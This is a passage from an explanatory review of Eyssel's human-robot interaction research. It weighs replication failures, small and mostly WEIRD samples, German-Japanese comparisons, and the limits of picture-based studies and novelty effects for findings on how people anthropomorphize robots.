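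Studies that measure people's existing loneliness also disagree. Jung and Hahn (2023), in *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts*, contrast the 2013 finding with a 2020 study by Li and colleagues, in which lonelier people anthropomorphized a humanlike robot less. Jung and Hahn suspected that the robot's appearance explained the contradiction. They showed 137 people, recruited mainly through Korean universities, a video of a humanoid (NAO), a robot dog or a machine-like robot on wheels. Lonelier people attributed slightly more experience to NAO, but the relationship was not significant. They tended to attribute less experience to the dog, and this relationship differed significantly from the one for NAO.

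Jung and Hahn predicted a difference between NAO and the machine-like robot that would account for the conflicting studies, but the difference was not significant. They still suggest that machine-likeness could partly explain the conflict, because lonelier people tended to attribute more experience to NAO but less to the machine-like robot. With about 46 people per robot, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

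Even the original link between loneliness and anthropomorphizing gadgets is now in doubt. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the studies by Epley and colleagues as a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before seeing any results. With a large sample, they found no robust association. In their response to the reviewers, *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750*, they add that many answers were at the bottom of the scale. If almost everyone denies that an alarm clock has free will, the ratings vary too little for loneliness to predict them. The main lesson they drew was that researchers should validate a measure before using it.

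Together, these studies give little reason to believe that loneliness generally makes robots seem more human. It may do so for certain people or with certain robots, but the experiments found effects in opposite directions.

The gender findings have held up better, but only in part. In 2026, Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli reproduced the effect of a robot's looks for masculine tasks but not for feminine ones. Their study was a conceptual replication with new pictures and tasks, so the different result for feminine tasks could reflect either the new materials or a change in attitudes since 2012.

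### Changes in research practice

Eyssel called for better methods before most of these results appeared. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara cite her 2017 paper on laboratory experiments as an early criticism of HRI practice, and name her among those who have pressed for more statistical rigour and better theory. Her later work follows some of this advice. The stapler study and the loneliness experiment both had predictions registered in advance, and Penner and Eyssel published a result that contradicted Eyssel's earlier one.

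She also took part in one of the field's first replications across several laboratories, *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot* (Strait, Lier and colleagues, 2020). In this effect, people who share a simple reaction task with a partner tend to respond more slowly when a signal meant for them appears on the partner's side, as though they were keeping the partner's part in mind. The team built software that made NAO behave identically at every site and ran the experiment in Germany, in the American Midwest and on the US-Mexico border. The samples, sized using a power analysis, had 47, 51 and 72 participants, and the effect appeared at all three sites.

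The published accounts differ on a second hypothesis, which concerned how participants perceived the robot. *Crisis Ahead?* reports that two of the three sites lost data, so the team could not examine the hypothesis at all three. Riek, Gunes and colleagues, including Strait, write in a 2022 article on reproducibility that the study did not find that perceived agency in the robot amplified the effect. Both accounts can be true if the surviving data showed no amplification, but that result would come from only one site and would not be a replication.

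The study shows that laboratories with different resources can run the same robot experiment, but it did not test Eyssel's earlier findings. Its measurement of reaction times succeeded, but it lost data in the part closest to her research, on how people perceive a robot.

Most HRI researchers would find such a project difficult. Robots are expensive and often unique, and their software is rarely available. Riek and colleagues cite a check of 800 papers from a 2017 robotics conference. Only 16 pointed to source code that the checkers could run, and 15 of those needed extensive extra work. Reviewers also tend to prefer new ideas and positive results. These obstacles matter less for the Armin experiment, which needs only pictures, a short text and a questionnaire, so its small sample would be relatively easy to fix.

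A larger replication project is still being planned. *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2024 workshop at the robotics conference RO-MAN, reported that nobody yet knew how serious the field's replication problem was. Its successor, *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), proposed a "Many Robots" project, in which several laboratories would repeat important experiments with real robots and broader samples. The organizers were still deciding which studies to repeat. They wanted to choose them for their theoretical or practical value, because critics of similar projects had objected to studies picked for being easy to run or often cited. The Armin experiment is easy to run and often cited, so it would need a better reason to be included, such as its test of whether in-group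 bias extends to machines.

### An objection to the focus on sample size

Not everyone in HRI thinks replication should be the priority. Kerstin Fischer, a linguist at the University of Southern Denmark, objected to a guide by Guy Hoffman and Xuan Zhao that uses 64 participants per condition in an example, the number needed for 80% power if the true effect is d = 0.50. Fischer (2020) argues in *Effect confirmed, patient dead* that such standards almost rule out field studies. Many workplaces have fewer than 64 employees, a school class has 20 to 30 children, and so much varies at once in a shopping mall that researchers would need hundreds of recordings.

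Laboratories can find the participants, but Fischer points out that volunteers tend to be interested in new technology and know they are in a safe experiment with nothing else to do. She also doubts that many controlled findings would replicate with other people or tasks, however large the sample, because researchers don't yet understand which circumstances matter. A robot's gesture or phrase also gets part of its meaning from how the interaction unfolds, and an experiment that varies one cue at a time will miss this.

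The argument about cost is strong for studies like the mock kitchen, where each participant needed a working Honda humanoid and an experimenter in the next room, but weak for experiments with pictures. Those can add participants without more robot sessions, and Dang and Liu had about 100 people per condition in their first study. Fischer's point about context applies to both kinds of study. If 172 German students rated Armin above Arman, researchers could be more confident that the label affects German students looking at pictures, but they would still know no more about Turkish students or people who live with a robot.

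## Who took part and what kind of robot they met

The 78 students who judged Armin and Arman were a typical WEIRD sample, meaning participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The psychologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues coined the acronym in 2010. They pointed out that most research on attitudes and behaviour relied on such people, often undergraduates, although researchers treated the results as true of everyone.

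### Participants in HRI research

Human-robot interaction (HRI) research shows the same pattern. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) examined 827 studies from the field's main conference between 2006 and 2022.

| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Study locations in Western countries | 203 of 272 (75%) |
| Participants with a Western nationality | 7,902 of 9,977 (79%) |
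| Studies with highly educated participants | 239 of 270 (89%) |
| Studies with an average age of 24 or under | 134 of 391 (34%) |

Each row covers only the studies that reported the detail. More than two thirds of the studies gave no location, so the true proportions could be higher or lower. Japan, which is also educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, accounts for 42 of the 69 non-Western locations. The other non-Western countries together make up a tenth of the total.

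Seaborn and colleagues also calculated how over-represented each nationality was:

ψ = (country's share of participants) / (country's share of world population)

A value of 1 means that a country supplies as many participants as expected from its population. The value was about 15 for the United States, 2.3 for Germany and 0.1 for India. Ireland had the highest value, 34, but only 213 participants, so a few studies can distort the figure for a small country.

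Two later reviews of narrower topics suggest that little has changed. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026) covers research on social robots in virtual and augmented reality. Participants ranged from primary-school children to people over 75, but the median ages were typical of students, and the Global South was nearly absent. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) covers 53 studies of trust and the uncanny valley, of which 22 recruited through universities or schools and 15 through online platforms.

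Recruiting online is the cheapest way to reach people who are not students, but online participants cannot meet a robot in person. Researchers with a limited budget therefore often have to choose between a broader sample and a more realistic encounter.

Students may also give higher ratings than other adults would. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), children and younger adults tend to anthropomorphize more than older adults. Higher ratings overall would not necessarily change the difference between two randomly assigned groups of students.

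Of 71 studies that recorded participants' field of study, background or programming experience, 50 included at least some people with a technical background, such as engineering or computer science students and researchers. Seaborn and colleagues warn that technical knowledge can bias results, but also note that people often respond socially to computers even when they know that computers are not people.

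Eyssel has also studied people who are not students. The participants in the mock kitchen were aged 20 to 61, and Reich and Eyssel (2013) surveyed a more varied group of Germans about service robots in the home. Respondents were fairly positive about the robots in general but hesitant to interact with one and not very eager to have one at home.

### Why the Armin result depends on the sample

The names Armin and Arman create an in-group and an out-group only for people who know the social division behind them. A student in Istanbul would presumably see Arman as the in-group robot. A German student with Turkish parents might identify with either robot or both. Many students in Osaka would recognise neither name, and both universities would be foreign to them.

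If researchers repeated the experiment word for word in Osaka and found no difference, that would not refute Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's hypothesis, because the text would not create the two groups there. A fair test would need new names and a new story, based on a local division that participants care about. Any difference from the German result could then come from the culture or from the new materials.

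The findings of the NAO experiment with arbitrary groups should generalise more easily to other countries, because the experimenters created the groups and participants needed no prior knowledge. Even so, people in some societies may favour an arbitrary team more strongly than people in others.

A picture of a robot can suggest a nationality even without a label. In *From "Made In" to Mukokuseki* (2024), participants tended to assign a nationality to humanoid robots but mostly not to industrial and mechanical ones. The more humanlike they found a humanoid, the more likely they were to give it a nationality, although the correlations were weak (about 0.2). A label such as "developed in Germany" may therefore reinforce or contradict what viewers already assume from the robot's face, and those assumptions may differ between countries.

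### Comparisons with Italy and Japan

Eyssel has done some cross-cultural work herself. *Mind attribution to androids* (Trovato and Eyssel, 2017) compared how Italian and Japanese adolescents attribute mind to androids, robots built to look like people. In 2018, Jasmin Bernotat and Eyssel compared Japanese and German attitudes to household robots. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* cites both papers, along with one by another team, as evidence that people in Eastern countries are more likely than people in Western ones to attribute mind to technology.

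The 2018 results are more complicated than that. Bernotat and Eyssel showed 36 Japanese and 66 German participants photographs of one of two robots in an online survey. Both robots had the same body, with arms and a wheeled base. Meka had a rectangular sensor head, while Floka had a cartoon-like face with eyes, a mouth and hair. Participants rated the robot from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Japanese, Meka | Japanese, Floka | German, Meka | German, Floka |
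|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | 2.65 | 2.63 | 3.80 | 4.36 |
| Experience (such as fear) | 2.61 | 3.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| Agency (such as planning) | 3.60 | 3.98 | 3.62 | 3.74 |

Japanese participants attributed more experience to the robots than German participants did, but no more agency, and they rated the robots as less humanlike. Bernotat and Eyssel had expected higher Japanese ratings on all three measures. They suggest that Shinto belief could explain this combination, since a thing need not resemble a person to have feelings if any object can have a soul.

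Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, found a similar split. Western participants were more likely to see a robot as humanlike, and East Asian participants were more likely to attribute mental states to it. If that pattern is real, it affects how anthropomorphism should be measured as well as the choice of participants. Eyssel's experiments often count mind attribution as a form of anthropomorphism, but a Japanese participant who attributes feelings to a robot may not be treating it as human.

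The German and Japanese participants in the 2018 study differed in more than nationality. The Japanese participants were on average seven years older and less educated, and 61% were men, compared with 38% of the Germans. Answers to the experience questions were also less consistent with one another in Japanese (Cronbach's alpha of 0.55 and 0.64 for the two robots) than in German (0.74 and 0.82). The translated scale may therefore have measured something slightly different.

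The Japanese participants were less willing than the Germans to accept the robots around them, which does not fit the popular belief that Japanese people love robots. Several told the researchers that they did not know enough about robots to judge one. Yet the Japanese participants said they would pay about €7,400 for the robot on average, compared with about €2,300 among the Germans. Individual answers varied so widely that a few very high figures could account for the gap.

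By contrast, in two experiments with 669 people, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2023) found that Japanese participants had more positive explicit attitudes to robots than Dutch participants, but found no such difference on implicit measures. Whether Japanese people seem keener on robots than Europeans may depend on which Europeans researchers study and how they measure attitudes.

Roselli, Lapomarda and Datteri also found mixed results when they reviewed this research in *How culture modulates anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction*, with a few studies finding no relationship between culture and anthropomorphism. They think the variety of methods is probably responsible.

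Another difficulty is that a country contains many cultures. Roselli, Lapomarda and colleagues (2026), in *Culture and anthropomorphism towards robots in middle school students*, therefore measured the cultural values of 85 pupils individually. The pupils did a word-sorting task, which measured how strongly they associated robots with human traits, and played a computer ball game in which they could include or ignore a robot. Some values were related to anthropomorphism, but the pattern differed between the tasks. The study tested several values on two tasks with only 85 pupils, so some of these relationships could be due to chance.

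The comparisons with Italy and Japan measure whether people in one country give higher ratings than people in another. They don't test whether a change that raises ratings in Germany also raises them elsewhere. This gap matters more for Eyssel's main findings, because researchers need that information to generalize from the Armin experiment. Ratings could be higher in Japan than in Germany even if a group label had exactly the same effect in both countries.

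The 2018 study came closest to testing this, because it varied the robot's head in both countries. Floka's face raised the experience rating by 0.71 among Japanese participants and by 0.09 among Germans. The difference between those two effects was not significant, but with an average of 18 Japanese participants per robot, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Neither comparison was designed to test a group label, a gendered face or a mismatched gesture. The three-site NAO study repeated one experiment in Germany and the United States, but it concerned reaction times.

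### Pictures and physical robots

Most of the participants in Eyssel's best-known experiments never met the robot they rated, and those who did spent only a few minutes with it:

| Experiment | What participants encountered | Contact | When they rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armin and Arman, 2012 | Pictures and a short text | None | After reading the text |
| Gendered faces, 2012 | Pictures of a robot's head | None | After seeing the pictures |
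| Kitchen, 2013 | Honda humanoid in the room | About 5 minutes | Straight afterwards |
| Quiz, 2018 | Robovie R2 in the room | About 5 minutes | Straight afterwards |
| Household robots, 2018 | Photographs from three angles | None | While looking at them |
| Recalled exclusion, 2020 | A picture of NAO and an imagined conversation | None | After imagining it |

A person who sees only a picture of a robot knows little about it beyond what the experimenters say, so a name or a sentence about its developers can have a large influence. Someone in the same room as the robot can also watch it move, hear its motors and notice when it pauses, so the same details might matter less.

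*A Robot by Any Other Frame* gives some support to this concern. In the study, a NAO robot worked with a user on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs. In a virtual setting, both the robot's behaviour and its framing (how the researchers described it) influenced how much mind people perceived in it, but neither did in the real world. The Armin experiment also tested framing, using only pictures.

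Changing what a physical robot does can still affect how people rate it. The mismatched gestures in the kitchen and the emotional reactions in the quiz both raised ratings. The Armin experiment changed only what people read about the robot, and this kind of effect needs more evidence from outside questionnaires.

Virtual reality is a possible compromise because participants can walk around a life-sized robot that the laboratory does not have to buy. But the studies in *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* often used short tasks too, and participants could not feel the robot when they touched it.

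### First meetings and the novelty effect

People often respond strongly to a device just because it is new, and the response fades as they get used to it. Researchers call this the novelty effect. It is a particular problem for experiments with robots, because few participants have spent time with one.

Roselli and colleagues illustrate the problem with young children, whose excitement at a new, moving object may hide what they really think of it. If a 12-year-old still treats the robot as having a mind after the novelty has gone, the robot is more likely to be the reason than the child's inexperience.

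Anthropomorphism may well fall over time. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which cites two of Eyssel's 2011 papers among others, people attribute more mind to a robot when they are trying to anticipate or explain its behaviour. A robot should need less explaining as it becomes familiar. Some people found the kitchen robot that pointed the wrong way "cheeky" after five minutes, but if it had kept misdirecting them for a month, they might just have thought it was broken.

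But anthropomorphism could also rise, since people who live with a robot may name it, make up stories about it and start to miss it when it is away for repair. A single session cannot show which tendency is stronger.

To find out whether novelty affected the ratings, researchers would have to ask the same people to rate the same robot on the same scale at the first meeting and again some weeks later, while maintaining the experimental conditions throughout. In the kitchen experiment, the average humanlikeness rating was 2.55 for the robot with mismatched gestures and 1.98 for the motionless one. If both ratings fell by 0.5 in a month, novelty would have inflated the scores but not the effect of the gestures. If only the gesturing robot's rating fell, to 2.0, the effect itself would have been a product of novelty. Researchers who followed only one group of users could not distinguish these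 two outcomes.

Long studies have their own weaknesses. Participants drop out, and those who stay are probably the ones who like the robot. Software updates change the robot's behavior, and family members or colleagues influence one another's opinions. A short experiment with random assignment avoids most of these problems and can isolate a cause, but it cannot show how long the effect would last.

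First impressions also matter in themselves. Someone who passes a cleaning robot in a railway station or asks a hotel robot for directions may spend only a few minutes near it and never see it again. With a household robot, the first impression can determine whether someone interacts with it again. Bernotat and Eyssel describe earlier research in a robot-equipped apartment, where participants were unwilling to interact with the robot because they did not feel able to judge what it could do.

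The short contact therefore matters more for some claims than for others. Customers often choose a product from a photograph and a few lines of text, so the Armin experiment was quite a realistic test of Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's advice to sell robots under local names. It is much weaker evidence of how a family would see Armin after living with the robot for a year.
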